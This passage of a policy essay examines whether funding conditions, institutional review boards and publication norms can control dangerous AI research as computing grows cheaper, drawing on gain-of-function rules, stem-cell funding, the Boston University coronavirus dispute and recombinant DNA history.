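# Funding conditions, institutional review and publication norms as controls on dangerous AI research as computing gets cheaper

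## What the question is and where it came from

Governments, universities and companies often restrain risky research through gatekeeping controls, which work because the controller can withhold money, approval or publication that the researcher needs. A funding condition is a rule that research must meet to receive or keep a funder's money. A review board is a committee that must approve, amend or refuse a research project before or while it runs. A publication norm is a shared rule or custom about what researchers release, when, and to whom. Biologists have worked under all three for decades, partly because so much of their work is dual-use, meaning that its results can be used to do both good and serious harm. Since the early 2010s, writers on AI risk have proposed extending these controls to AI research.

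The worry is that funding conditions, institutional review and publication norms only constrain people who need a grant, an employer or a journal. Cheaper computing may reduce that need, since someone who can pay for a project alone doesn't need anyone's approval.

### Which AI research counts as dangerous

The phrase "dangerous AI research" covers at least three activities, which differ considerably in cost and in who can attempt them.

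One kind of dangerous AI research is training a more capable general system. A company might train the successor to its language model with ten times the computing power, without knowing in advance whether the new model will be able to break into computer networks, for example. Early writers were mostly concerned with the end point of this work, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, describe as AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains, including new ones. They were concerned with catastrophes that seriously damage human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths.

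Building a specialised model with a harmful use is a much smaller undertaking. Suppose a chemist has a model that screens candidate drugs and marks them down for toxicity. Its ordinary use is benign, but if the chemist reverses the toxicity scoring, the same software searches for poisons.

The remaining activity is automating AI research itself, as when a laboratory sets AI agents to write the code and run the experiments for its next model. The danger is speed. Sotala and Yampolskiy compare the effect to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how fast the whole job can be done. If people must still do half the work and machines do the rest instantly, the project runs at most twice as fast. If people must do only one per cent, it can run up to a hundred times as fast. Progress can therefore look manageable for a long time and then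 accelerate sharply as the last human tasks are automated.

### How an AI model is made

A modern AI model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. For a language model, the training software feeds in a passage of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual word, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this step over an enormous body of text.

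Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetical steps such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. A model with 10 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, needs about 6 × 10²² FLOP. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take roughly 42,000 hours over this, and a thousand such chips would take under two days. At an assumed rent of two dollars per chip-hour the bill comes to about $83,000, before wages, data and failed attempts. The developer need not own any chips: companies such as Amazon and Google, as Sotala and Yampolskiy already noted, rent out large amounts of computing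 power by the hour.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually to teach it a skill or change how it responds. By the formula, fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about four chip-hours, which is one ten-thousandth of the compute used in the original run.

The gap in cost between training a large model and fine-tuning it matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Someone who downloads one pays only for the fine-tuning, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A funder or review board that blocks large training runs may therefore have no effect on the fine-tuning of models that are already public.

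### The early proposals

According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the American appeals judge and law professor Richard Posner suggested in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) a law requiring a federal catastrophic risks assessment board to review scientific projects in dangerous areas. The board would forbid any project that it found to create an undue risk to human survival.

Posner concentrated on asteroid impacts, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism more than on AI. *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) rather exasperated review of his book, reports that Posner set superintelligent machines aside because they would need decades of further science.

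Posner weighed such risks by cost-benefit analysis, which can leave a board wide latitude, as the case of a new accelerator at Brookhaven, an American laboratory, shows. Some physicists had considered whether collisions in the machine could start a chain reaction that would destroy the Earth. Posner valued that loss at $600 trillion and assumed a chance of one in ten million per year. The expected loss is then $60 million a year, or about $500 million over a ten-year operating life after discounting, which turns the project's net value of $400 million into a net loss of $100 million. Parson repeated the calculation with an upper bound of one in 500 million, from an assessment at the European laboratory CERN. The expected loss fell to $10 million, and the accelerator passed. Both probabilities were defensible, so a board could have approved or rejected the project in good faith.

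Parson also contrasted accelerators with bioterrorism. An accelerator is so large and expensive that the decision to build it falls under public control anyway, whereas he called the capabilities behind bioterrorism "cheap, widely dispersed, and tightly linked with beneficial applications". He thought the relevant knowledge was close to impossible to control, which left restrictions on scientific and civil liberties as the main way to reduce the risk. In today's AI research, the largest training runs resemble the accelerator, while fine-tuning a downloaded model looks much more like the bioterrorism case.

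The proposal for boards specific to AI came from Yampolskiy and Fox (2012), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*. Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Fox was an associate of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. They modelled their proposal on the institutional review boards that have overseen university research in medicine and the social sciences since the 1970s. They conceded that these boards have little formal power to enforce their decisions, but noted that the boards have still managed to regulate experiments. Their other precedent was the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed safety standards for work on recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different sources) and ruled out some experiments, including the cloning of pathogens. Yampolskiy and Fox observed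 that scientists had largely kept to those guidelines, even though a laboratory could have gained an edge by breaking them. Both precedents mostly concern scientists inside institutions, so they are limited evidence about people who work outside one.

Under the proposal, a team of AI experts trained in the ethical questions would read each research plan and decide whether it was narrow AI or might lead to AGI. Plans that might lead to AGI would face measures ranging from supervision to funding limits to a partial or complete ban. Safety work would be encouraged as long as its risks were not out of proportion to its benefits.

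This sorting rule misses some dangerous narrow AI. Yampolskiy and Fox gave mail sorting and spellchecking as examples of harmless narrow AI, but the drug-screening model that searches for poisons is narrow too, and a board that applied the test as written would let it through. Earlier in the paper, they cite a forecast by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that by 2049 a thousand dollars will buy more computing power than the entire human species possesses, to show how far machines might outstrip people. They don't discuss what a review board could do about a researcher who has a thousand dollars and no university.

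*Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies through international law* (Wilson, 2013) offered the most detailed legal proposal. Wilson, who had trained as a lawyer and worked with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, wanted a single treaty covering bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. A body of scientists, lawyers, officials and civil society representatives would examine each technology. If they found "reasonable grounds for concern" that its risk exceeded an acceptable level, member states would have to regulate it or prohibit it until further research was done, and the technology's proponents would bear the burden of rebutting the finding. States could keep the power to override the experts by a majority or two-thirds vote.

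The treaty would also cover publication. A subsidiary body would judge when the risk of releasing a result outweighed the benefit, and researchers would then have to redact the sensitive parts but could publish the rest.

Wilson saw more clearly than the others that a control tied to public money would miss privately funded researchers. He wanted the same rules for government and privately funded projects, and he wanted laboratories above a certain threshold of danger to register internationally, give notice of regulated work and open their records to inspectors. He knew that biology was getting cheaper, with custom DNA on sale to amateurs for a few thousand dollars, and he endorsed a proposal to license DNA synthesis machines and fit them with electronic locators. These controls on equipment would apply even to researchers who wanted neither a grant nor a publication. He also wanted states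 to cap the number of hazardous laboratories at what regulators could effectively oversee. That assumes regulators can find and count the laboratories, but someone who fine-tunes a model on rented chips has no laboratory to register.

The treaty remains a proposal. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden later argued that the right to life in international human rights law already obliges states to act against existential risk from AI, but they acknowledged that no legal framework for this currently exists.

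Sotala and Yampolskiy compared these schemes with alternatives in their 2015 survey of the field. The legal scholar John McGinnis, for example, thought governments should leave AGI development unregulated and fund research into safe designs. A government could also combine the two approaches, using both boards and grants to help safety work outpace work on capability. But as Sotala and Yampolskiy acknowledge, nobody knows with much confidence which lines of work to speed up and which to slow down.

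The objections they collected are mostly practical. One uncooperative country could undo the whole arrangement. Developers who regard the rules as a nuisance may comply with the wording but ignore the purpose. AI researcher Ben Goertzel and a co-author argued that no clear line separates narrow AI from AGI and that attempts to draw one have failed, which is a serious problem for any board whose first task is to draw that line.

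The objection most relevant to cheap computing is that AGI could be developed in secret. Several writers in the survey thought it would be much easier to hide than nuclear weapons development, which needs substantial infrastructure. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that cutting-edge research tends to require major investments, which even fairly modest surveillance might plausibly detect. This seems right as long as the investments stay large. But they also describe a "computing overhang", in which hardware improves faster than software, so that by the time anyone works out how to build an AGI, there is enough cheap hardware to run thousands or millions of copies. They treat this mainly as a reason machines might become powerful quickly, but it also weakens their reply about secrecy, because the spending that surveillance was supposed to detect would no longer be large.

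They still favoured regulation. Many technologies have come under international rules despite similar difficulties, and they thought an AGI arms race would be one of the worst possible scenarios. They reached no conclusion about which form of regulation would work best.

### Coverage, detection and enforcement

Much of the disagreement in these texts comes from running together different ways in which a control can fail. Three measures keep them apart.

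- Coverage is the share of dangerous projects that reach the control. A researcher who pays for the work privately and submits nothing to a board lowers its coverage.
- Detection is the share of those projects that the control recognises as dangerous. A board that passes the poison-searching model because it is "narrow" has a detection problem.
- Enforcement is the share of the recognised projects that the control stops. It falls when a researcher can ignore a refusal or take the project elsewhere.

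Since each share applies to what is left from the step before, the share of all dangerous projects that a control stops is the product of the three:

stopped = coverage × detection × enforcement.

Suppose a board reviews 90 of every 100 dangerous projects, recognises the danger in 80 per cent of those, and stops 90 per cent of the ones it recognises. It stops about 65. If it reviews only 30 but is just as competent and strict, it stops about 22. Better reviewers could not make up the loss, because even a board that recognised and stopped every dangerous project it reviewed would stop only 30.

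A board could score perfectly on detection by flagging every proposal it received, so the number of harmless projects it delays has to count against it. The shares also treat all dangerous projects alike, although one that could kill millions matters more than many that could not. The combined effect of several controls depends on whether they miss the same projects. Two controls that each stop half of all dangerous projects would together stop three quarters if their failures were unrelated, but if the same self-funded researchers escape both, the total stays at half.

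## Funding conditions: controlling research through money

A funding condition takes effect when a researcher accepts the funder's terms in order to get the money. Under a prohibition, the funder refuses to pay for a given kind of work. For example, since January 2026 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of biomedical research, has refused to pay for studies that use human fetal tissue from elective abortions, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes. Under a temporary pause, the funder withholds money while officials decide on lasting rules. If the funder requires approval before award, the work stays eligible, but the funder pays nothing until a reviewer approves it. A funder can also penalize a breach of the terms by ending a grant or barring a researcher from new ones.

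Some conditions cover only the funded project, while others cover the whole institution. NIH (2026) calls its guidelines for recombinant DNA work a "term and condition of award", and they apply to the institutions that NIH supports. A university that breaks them in one laboratory can put other laboratories' grants at risk. This is the main way a funder can influence research it isn't paying for.

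Unlike a funding condition, a law also applies to people who receive no funding. In the US, the Federal Select Agent Program legally restricts who may possess, use or transfer listed pathogens and toxins. Beyond that program, no single federal law on biosafety and biosecurity carries enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). Keeping a listed pathogen in a garage without permission is an offence, but someone who modifies an unlisted organism there without federal money can usually ignore NIH's guidelines without breaking any federal law.

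Governments like funding conditions partly because they can change them without waiting for a legislature, but this power has legal limits. NIH terminated more than 2,500 grants between March and June 2025, and federal judges ordered some of those cuts reversed, according to *HHS to stop funding 'dangerous' life sciences research* in Becker's Hospital Review.

### From the 2014 pause to the 2025 order

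The longest-running attempt to control dangerous research through money concerns gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a biological agent new or stronger properties, some of them dangerous. In 2012, two research groups published studies in which they modified the H5N1 bird flu virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets, which have respiratory systems similar to ours. Supporters thought the work showed which mutations to watch for in nature, while critics thought it had created the kind of virus people feared.

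In autumn 2014, the US government paused funding for experiments it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for reviewing such proposals before funding them. The framework covered only projects expected to create, transfer or use enhanced versions of pathogens that could already cause a pandemic.

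The HHS committee is publicly known to have reviewed only three projects in its first five years. Few scientists may have proposed such work, the prospect of review may have put them off, or NIH staff may have failed to refer projects they should have. Outsiders have had trouble telling which explanation is right. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, the congressional audit agency, found that HHS told other federal bodies how many higher-risk projects it had but did not report this more widely. We can learn almost nothing from three reviews about coverage or detection, in the previous section's sense, unless we also know how many dangerous proposals there were.

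A May 2024 policy then merged the 2017 rules with older ones on dual-use research from 2012 and 2014. NIH published its plan to carry out the policy in January 2025. According to *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025), the rules barred federal funding for covered work in seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

The policy had little time to operate. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to replace it and to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. NIH issued a notice in June. According to the University of Maine's summary for its researchers, NIH would terminate support for such projects in countries of concern or countries without adequate oversight, and suspend it everywhere else. Both the terminations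 and the suspensions covered unfunded collaborations. The Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky 'gain of function' research 'effective immediately'* noted that grantees had until 30 June, less than two weeks, to report any of their own work that met the definition.

### How the July 2026 policy works

The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya described it as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy uses all the forms of funding condition described above.

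Suppose a virologist wants a federal grant to study why one strain of an animal virus infects mammals and a related strain doesn't. Before she applies, she must decide whether her project is dangerous gain-of-function research, potentially so, or neither, and attest to her answer in writing. The definition has two parts. The work must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

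- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- helping it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable, or better at spreading
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The work must also be capable of causing significant harm to society, for instance through an uncontrolled outbreak or large agricultural losses. Government agencies may not fund research that meets both conditions. "Potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which *could* lead to one of these outcomes, stays eligible only if further review establishes that it won't fall into the prohibited category.

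If our virologist thinks her project may qualify, she takes it to her university's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. Together they weigh the risks and benefits before she submits the proposal. If an agency is seriously considering the project, they must also write a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan, which includes safeguards, such as restricted laboratory access, and changes to the experiments.

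Many universities already have such a committee under the earlier rules. At the University of North Texas Health, it is a subset of the biosafety committee that excludes the community members (*Institutional Review Entity Charter*, 2026). The new policy encourages but doesn't require universities to include local people.

The plan then goes to a single independent third-party body that reviews plans for the whole government. Its members are to include biologists, clinicians, ethicists, and security and law enforcement specialists. It should make a recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable", or within 30 days in expedited cases, such as a declared health emergency or work critical to national security. The funding agency makes the final decision. Having a single body should at least stop one agency from funding what another would refuse.

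If the virologist gets the grant, she must follow the plan, and her university's committee checks at least once a year that she does. If it seems like the work may meet the definition of prohibited research, she must stop immediately and notify the committee and the agency within 24 hours.

Most of these controls apply only when somebody recognises a possible danger. A researcher who attests that her project is harmless skips the full assessment and review by the independent body. But a university official certifies the application, and the agency has to look for dangerous projects that applicants have missed. The independent body may also audit up to 25 per cent of these attestations a year, chosen at random.

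At the maximum audit rate of 25 per cent a year, someone who filed one false attestation a year for three years would have a 58 per cent chance of at least one audit (1 − 0.75³), and the auditor would still have to spot the problem. Because the audits are optional, the actual chance of an audit could be much lower.

The penalties are heavy enough to partly make up for this. An agency can immediately revoke a researcher's current funding and bar her from federal life-sciences money for up to five years. It can also treat her violation as her university's, which exposes the university to the same penalties. Award terms must also state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. That wording matters under the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue recipients who knowingly make false claims for federal money and recover three times its losses. Mondaq's *New Federal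 Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a legal commentary, lists this among the risks for institutions. A university with hundreds of federal grants therefore has a strong reason to police its own staff.

The definition may be harder to apply than the penalties. According to Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, earlier policies relied mainly on lists of pathogens, whereas the new one covers any biological agent and classifies research by what it could lead to. This catches dangerous work on unlisted organisms, but reviewers must now judge possible outcomes instead of checking whether a pathogen is on a list. "Substantial risk" puts a project in the prohibited category, while a "non-trivial likelihood" of a bad outcome makes it only potentially dangerous. The policy gives no number for either,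 so two honest reviewers could easily disagree. For this reason, RAND's working paper *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urges agencies to adopt defined, objective criteria.

### What the policy leaves out

The policy prohibits federal funding, but private funding remains lawful. An institution that takes federal life-sciences money must evaluate all its life-sciences research against the definitions, whoever pays for it. Each year, it must also tell its main federal funder about any privately funded projects that are dangerous or potentially dangerous. The U.S. Government "strongly" encourages the institution to have procedures for stopping these projects but doesn't require them. An institution with no federal money doesn't have to report its projects. The policy encourages it to set up similar oversight and warns that failing to do so may count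 against it if it later applies for federal funds, but this doesn't deter a company that never intends to apply.

They acknowledge this in a footnote on the first page, where they write that "additional statutory action is required" to stop all such research by US entities, and that an interagency group will explore options for privately funded work. GAO had for some time been asking for a single federal body to evaluate high-containment laboratories and the combined risk of pathogen research, including private research. As of December 2025, nobody had set one up.

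Congress has considered stronger controls, though still mostly through funding. GAO describes a February 2025 Senate bill that would deny federal research grants to any institution that conducts certain gain-of-function research. A university would have to choose between one privately funded project and all its federal grant income, which is a much stronger incentive than a duty to report. The bill would not affect a laboratory without federal grants.

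The other large gap, and the one closest to AI, is computational work. The policy doesn't prohibit "purely computational" research, including developing models and software and using them to design new biological agents, unless the work involves an entity of concern (a country, institution or person on a government list). If a researcher then proposes to make an agent designed on a computer, the policy applies to that proposal. A federal grant could therefore pay for training an AI model that designs viruses, as long as nobody proposes to make them. The White House will convene a group to monitor the overlap between AI and biology, but Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reported that the policy doesn't prohibit funding for biological research that uses AI.

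This exemption is reasonable in that a design on a computer infects nobody and may not work, and a blanket restriction would cover a great deal of ordinary drug discovery. However, it relies on some other control applying before a design becomes an organism. Screening of DNA orders might provide that control for people who buy from a supplier. But if someone publishes the model's parameters, the government has given up its only chance to attach a condition, since the model can't be recalled.

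### Implementation since July

The policy sets two different deadlines for agency guidance. Its opening section gives agencies 180 days, until 16 January 2027, while its implementation section gives them 120 days, which ended on 17 November 2026. NIH's notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), uses the 120-day deadline and allows 90 days for the independent review body.

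NIH seems to have missed it. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's compliance list still had the policy on its watchlist of future changes, with advice that institutions keep monitoring agencies and no record of NIH guidance on the policy. The list could have been out of date, but it included an NIH notice issued on 16 November and NIH's guidance of 13 November on a separate DNA synthesis policy, so whoever maintains it was following NIH closely.

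In the meantime, NIH has said that projects flagged in 2025 remain paused until it sets its own requirements. The pause began as a stopgap in June 2025 and had lasted about seventeen months by late November 2026. To the people running those projects, it probably feels more and more like a ban. The delay also means that the attestations, audits and independent review have no track record yet, so any judgement about how well they detect dangerous work can only be based on their design.

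### When other funders fill the gap: embryonic stem cells

Human embryonic stem cell research is a better-documented case of how researchers respond when a government withdraws its money from a field but leaves the work legal. These cells can develop into almost any tissue in the body, and scientists originally obtained them by destroying human embryos a few days old. Since 1996, Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos. James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin first isolated the cells in 1998 with money from the company Geron.

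On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal grants could pay for research on human embryonic stem cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory) only if the lines already existed on that date. The objection was moral and had little to do with safety, but the rule resembled other funding conditions in that it made some work ineligible for federal money and left everyone free to do it with other money.

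Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, tried to measure the effect. The field was new and growing everywhere, so simply comparing American output before and after 2001 would have mixed the policy's effect with that growth. They used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in a group that a policy affects and subtracts the change in a group that it doesn't, so that trends common to both cancel out. They measured research activity by citations, because a later paper that cites a foundational paper on embryonic stem cells is probably building on it. They then tested whether work by US scientists fell behind the level that the comparisons would predict.

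"Growing Stem Cells: The Impact of Federal Funding Policy on the U.S. Scientific Frontier" estimated that US research on embryonic stem cells fell 35 to 40 per cent below its expected level after the government limited federal funding for it in 2001. The shortfall was concentrated between 2001 and 2003 and then shrank. Scientists at elite US institutions and those with collaborators abroad led the recovery.

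Researchers began to receive replacement funding at about that time. In 2004, a Harvard group led by Douglas Melton announced 17 new cell lines created with private support, including from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. That November, Californians voted for Proposition 71, which authorised $3 billion in state bonds for stem-cell research over about ten years. Connecticut, New Jersey, New York and other states set up their own programmes. By the time President Obama lifted the 2001 restriction in 2009, researchers had been working around it for years.

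This suggests that a funding condition can slow a field considerably at first, but the slowdown may not last if other funders want the work done. It also changes who does the research. Scientists at rich or well-connected institutions found other money or partners, while those who depended on federal grants found this harder. If the same happened with dangerous research, a funding condition would mostly stop the people with the fewest alternatives, who aren't necessarily the most dangerous.

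I think the comparison has limits, because stem cells offered possible treatments for common diseases and attracted donors and voters who wanted to defy the restriction. Research that makes a virus more transmissible has fewer supporters. The estimate also covers all US work in the field, including federally funded studies of the approved lines, so it doesn't isolate the effect on the restricted work.

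The issue returned in January 2026, when NIH stopped reviewing new embryonic stem-cell lines for its registry of lines eligible for federal funding. Lines it had already approved remain eligible.

### When nobody agrees whose money it was: Boston University

Both the 2001 rule and the 2017 framework relied on being able to tell which research a grant pays for. A dispute in October 2022 over a coronavirus study at Boston University showed how difficult that can be.

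The researchers wanted to know why the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus caused milder disease than earlier strains. They gave an early strain Omicron's spike, the protein the virus uses to enter cells. In a preprint, they reported that the combined virus killed 80 per cent of infected mice, which were of a type bred to be highly susceptible. The early strain killed all such mice, while Omicron caused only mild illness in them. They concluded that Omicron's mildness came mainly from parts of the virus other than the spike.

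After newspapers reported the mortality figure, Emily Erbelding, an official at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (the part of NIH that funds most such work), told the news outlet STAT that the group's grant applications had not described this experiment. She said its progress reports had not made clear that it was doing work that might enhance a dangerous pathogen, and that the institute would have expected to discuss the experiment first.

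The university replied that it had no duty to disclose the experiment. Its own biosafety committee and Boston's public health commission had approved the work, and the university had paid for it. The preprint acknowledged federal grants, but the university said these had helped develop tools and platforms the researchers used and had not funded the study directly. The university also denied that the study was gain-of-function research, because the combined virus was less deadly in mice than the early strain.

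The disagreement was therefore partly about accounting. Laboratories share equipment, cell cultures, staff and methods among projects, and several funders may have paid for each of these resources. If a grant's conditions cover every later use of a tool it paid for, they apply to a very large amount of research. If they cover only the experiments named in the application, a university can avoid them by moving a sensitive experiment to its own budget.

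The new virus was far more lethal than Omicron but somewhat less lethal than the early strain. A rule against making a pathogen more harmful therefore needs to specify the baseline for comparison.

In November 2021, HHS added certain laboratory combinations of the original SARS virus and the COVID-19 virus to the select agent list, which carries legally binding restrictions. That addition didn't cover the Boston virus, because both of its parts came from strains of the COVID-19 virus.

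Under the July 2026 policy, the accounting dispute would matter less. Because Boston University receives federal life-sciences money, it would have to evaluate such an experiment regardless of who paid for it, and report it if it met either definition. It would not need the independent body's approval if it had funded the experiment entirely by itself. The baseline is still unclear because the new definition also refers to "enhancing the harmful consequences" of an agent without specifying what to compare them with.

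### How much AI research depends on public money

One limit of funding conditions in AI is that public money supports little of the work. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that US government agencies outside defence spent $1.5 billion on AI in 2021, compared with more than $340 billion by companies worldwide. The comparison overstates industry's lead in research spending because the company total includes products and acquisitions as well as research, and the public figure covers only one country.

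The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion in 2024 on computing for research and development, which includes experiments and training but not serving users. That is about seven times what the US National Science Foundation, one of the main public funders of academic AI research, says it spends on AI each year (more than $700 million).

The imbalance is greatest for the most capable models. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that companies produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024. If every public funder refused to pay for training dangerous general-purpose models, the restriction would therefore cover very few of them.

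Public money matters more for other kinds of AI research. Universities still publish most AI papers, and academic groups often build the specialised models used in biology and chemistry. Some of these researchers depend on grants as virologists do, and a condition on those grants could affect what they build and release. But such models can also be cheap to adapt. The fine-tuning run in the earlier example would cost about $8, which a graduate student could pay out of pocket if a grant didn't cover it. California, by contrast, had to issue bonds to replace federal stem-cell money.

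### The conditions AI funders attach

Public funders already attach conditions to AI research, but most concern who does the work, who they work with, and how they treat people and data. Few address how dangerous the resulting system could be.

In the US, National Science Foundation applicants must disclose their other sources of support and their foreign affiliations. The foundation also leads the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers free access to computing, data and models. Applicants must be based in the US and describe their project, so someone reads the plan before they get access. This review could serve as a control, but it mainly assesses merit, feasibility and need. AI research has no equivalent of the July 2026 policy, which has a prohibited category and a single independent reviewer for the whole government.

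UK Research and Innovation, the UK's main public research funder, requires the institutions it supports to meet ethical and legal standards and to manage the security risks of international collaboration, including the risk that a partner might misuse the results. The UK government allocates time on public supercomputers such as Isambard-AI in Bristol through competitive calls, which also lets a public body refuse a project.

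The EU comes closest to reviewing the research itself. Horizon Europe, its main research programme, funds only work that focuses exclusively on civil applications. Applicants must complete an ethics self-assessment with a section on AI, and must say whether their results could be misused. Independent experts examine the proposals that raise serious issues, and the European Commission can write the experts' requirements into the grant agreement, making them a condition of payment. The AI questions mainly cover issues such as discrimination, human oversight and effects on individuals, so applicants could answer them well and still produce a model with dangerous capabilities.

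A funder could fairly easily add the missing question to any of these forms. Stanford University has already made some of its internal AI grants depend on a review of the project's wider social risks. Applicants would state what harmful capabilities the model might have and whether they plan to release its parameters, and the funder would withhold the money until a qualified reviewer had checked the answers. This would give publicly funded AI research something like the approval stage that US virologists now face, but it would somewhat delay many harmless projects.

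## Review boards for research, from human subjects to AI

If a funder asked applicants about dangerous capabilities, someone competent would have to read the answers. In universities, a review board usually does that job. Boards rule on projects in advance, and most can also suspend work that departs from the plan they approved.

Review boards look for different risks depending on whom they are meant to protect. Human-subjects boards, known in the US as institutional review boards (IRBs), protect the people researchers experiment on or collect data about. Biosafety committees protect laboratory staff and the public from organisms that might escape. A few newer boards consider how a project could affect society once other people use its results, and the institutional review entities under the July 2026 US policy do some of this for pathogen research. A language model that can break into computer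 networks may harm nobody during training, so a board that looks only at the experiment will have little reason to object.

### Why most AI research escapes human-subjects review

American institutional review boards (IRBs) exist largely because of the Tuskegee syphilis study. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service tracked the disease in hundreds of Black men in Alabama while withholding treatment and deceiving them about their illness. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, and the *Belmont Report* of 1979 set out the principles behind the current federal regulation, the Common Rule. An IRB must have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. If it refuses to approve a study, university officials can't overrule it.

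The Common Rule applies to research that a participating federal agency conducts or supports, and only if the research involves a human subject. It defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher does one of two things:

- obtains information or biological samples by intervening or interacting with the person, and then uses or studies them
- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information or identifiable samples.

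Most dangerous AI research neither studies people nor uses their private information. A developer who trains a language model on public web pages is studying the model, not the people who wrote the pages, and what people publish openly generally isn't private information. A chemist who searches for poisons works with molecules. A laboratory that sets AI agents to write code for its next model may involve no outside people. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) report in *ESR* that IRBs such as the one at their own university, Stanford, consider research about an algorithm outside their remit, and that most AI research there goes ahead without IRB review.

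Review is also limited when a project does involve human subjects. Under 45 CFR 46.111, the Common Rule's section on approval, the IRB must weigh risks to subjects against the expected benefits, including the value of the knowledge, but it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as risks within its responsibility. Suppose a laboratory recruits 200 volunteers to test whether a chatbot can talk people into revealing their passwords. The IRB must make sure that the laboratory treats the volunteers fairly and keeps their real passwords safe, but it should not count the possibility that fraudsters will later use the same chatbot on millions of people.

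This restriction is sensible because without it, a board could block a study of policing or welfare if its members disliked what politicians might do with the findings. A government could make an exception for AI, but IRB members, who mostly know medicine or social science, would then have to judge what a model might be able to do before anyone had trained it.

### Recombinant DNA: a pause that became a rule

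The strongest precedent for reviewing research because of its possible effects on people outside the study comes from biology. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried about what the bacteria might do if they escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

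In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and on joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The request had no legal force, but nobody is known to have defied it. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where about 140 people, most of them scientists, replaced it with a system that required stronger containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous. Containment included secure laboratories and strains of bacteria so weakened that they would probably die outside the laboratory.

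NIH turned these recommendations into its Guidelines in June 1976. They banned some experiments at first, including the deliberate release of modified organisms, and required institutions to set up local committees, now called institutional biosafety committees. Each committee must now have at least five members, two of them from outside the institution.

Companies without NIH money did not have to follow these rules, but the leading ones said they would. From 1980, an NIH scheme let firms submit their projects voluntarily while protecting their trade secrets. Eli Lilly, for example, sought NIH's agreement before growing insulin-producing bacteria in large batches.

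These firms had self-interested motives as well as public spirit. In 1977 Congress considered several bills that would have extended the rules to private laboratories. Without waiting for Congress, Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, passed an ordinance applying the Guidelines to all recombinant DNA work in the city, whoever paid for it. A drug company would also need the Food and Drug Administration to approve its products, so it had reason to stay on good terms with federal officials.

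Compliance was good but imperfect. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, were racing a Harvard group to clone the insulin gene. They used a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the clones and repeated the work with a certified one. The public learned of the breach months later from a journalist at *Science*.

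Two features of this history matter a great deal for AI. First, the field was small, its members mostly knew one another, and most of them relied on NIH, so almost every relevant project reached a committee. Second, the feared hazards largely failed to appear, and NIH began to relax the rules within a few years. This makes the committees' success hard to measure, because a committee that misses harmless violations looks just as effective as one that catches them all.

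### Stanford's review of risks to society

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) is an attempt to give AI research scrutiny that IRBs leave out. Its founders tied it to grant money because, as Bernstein and colleagues put it, funding is a rare moment of leverage in a university. A large AI institute on campus agreed not to release a grant until the project had completed the review.

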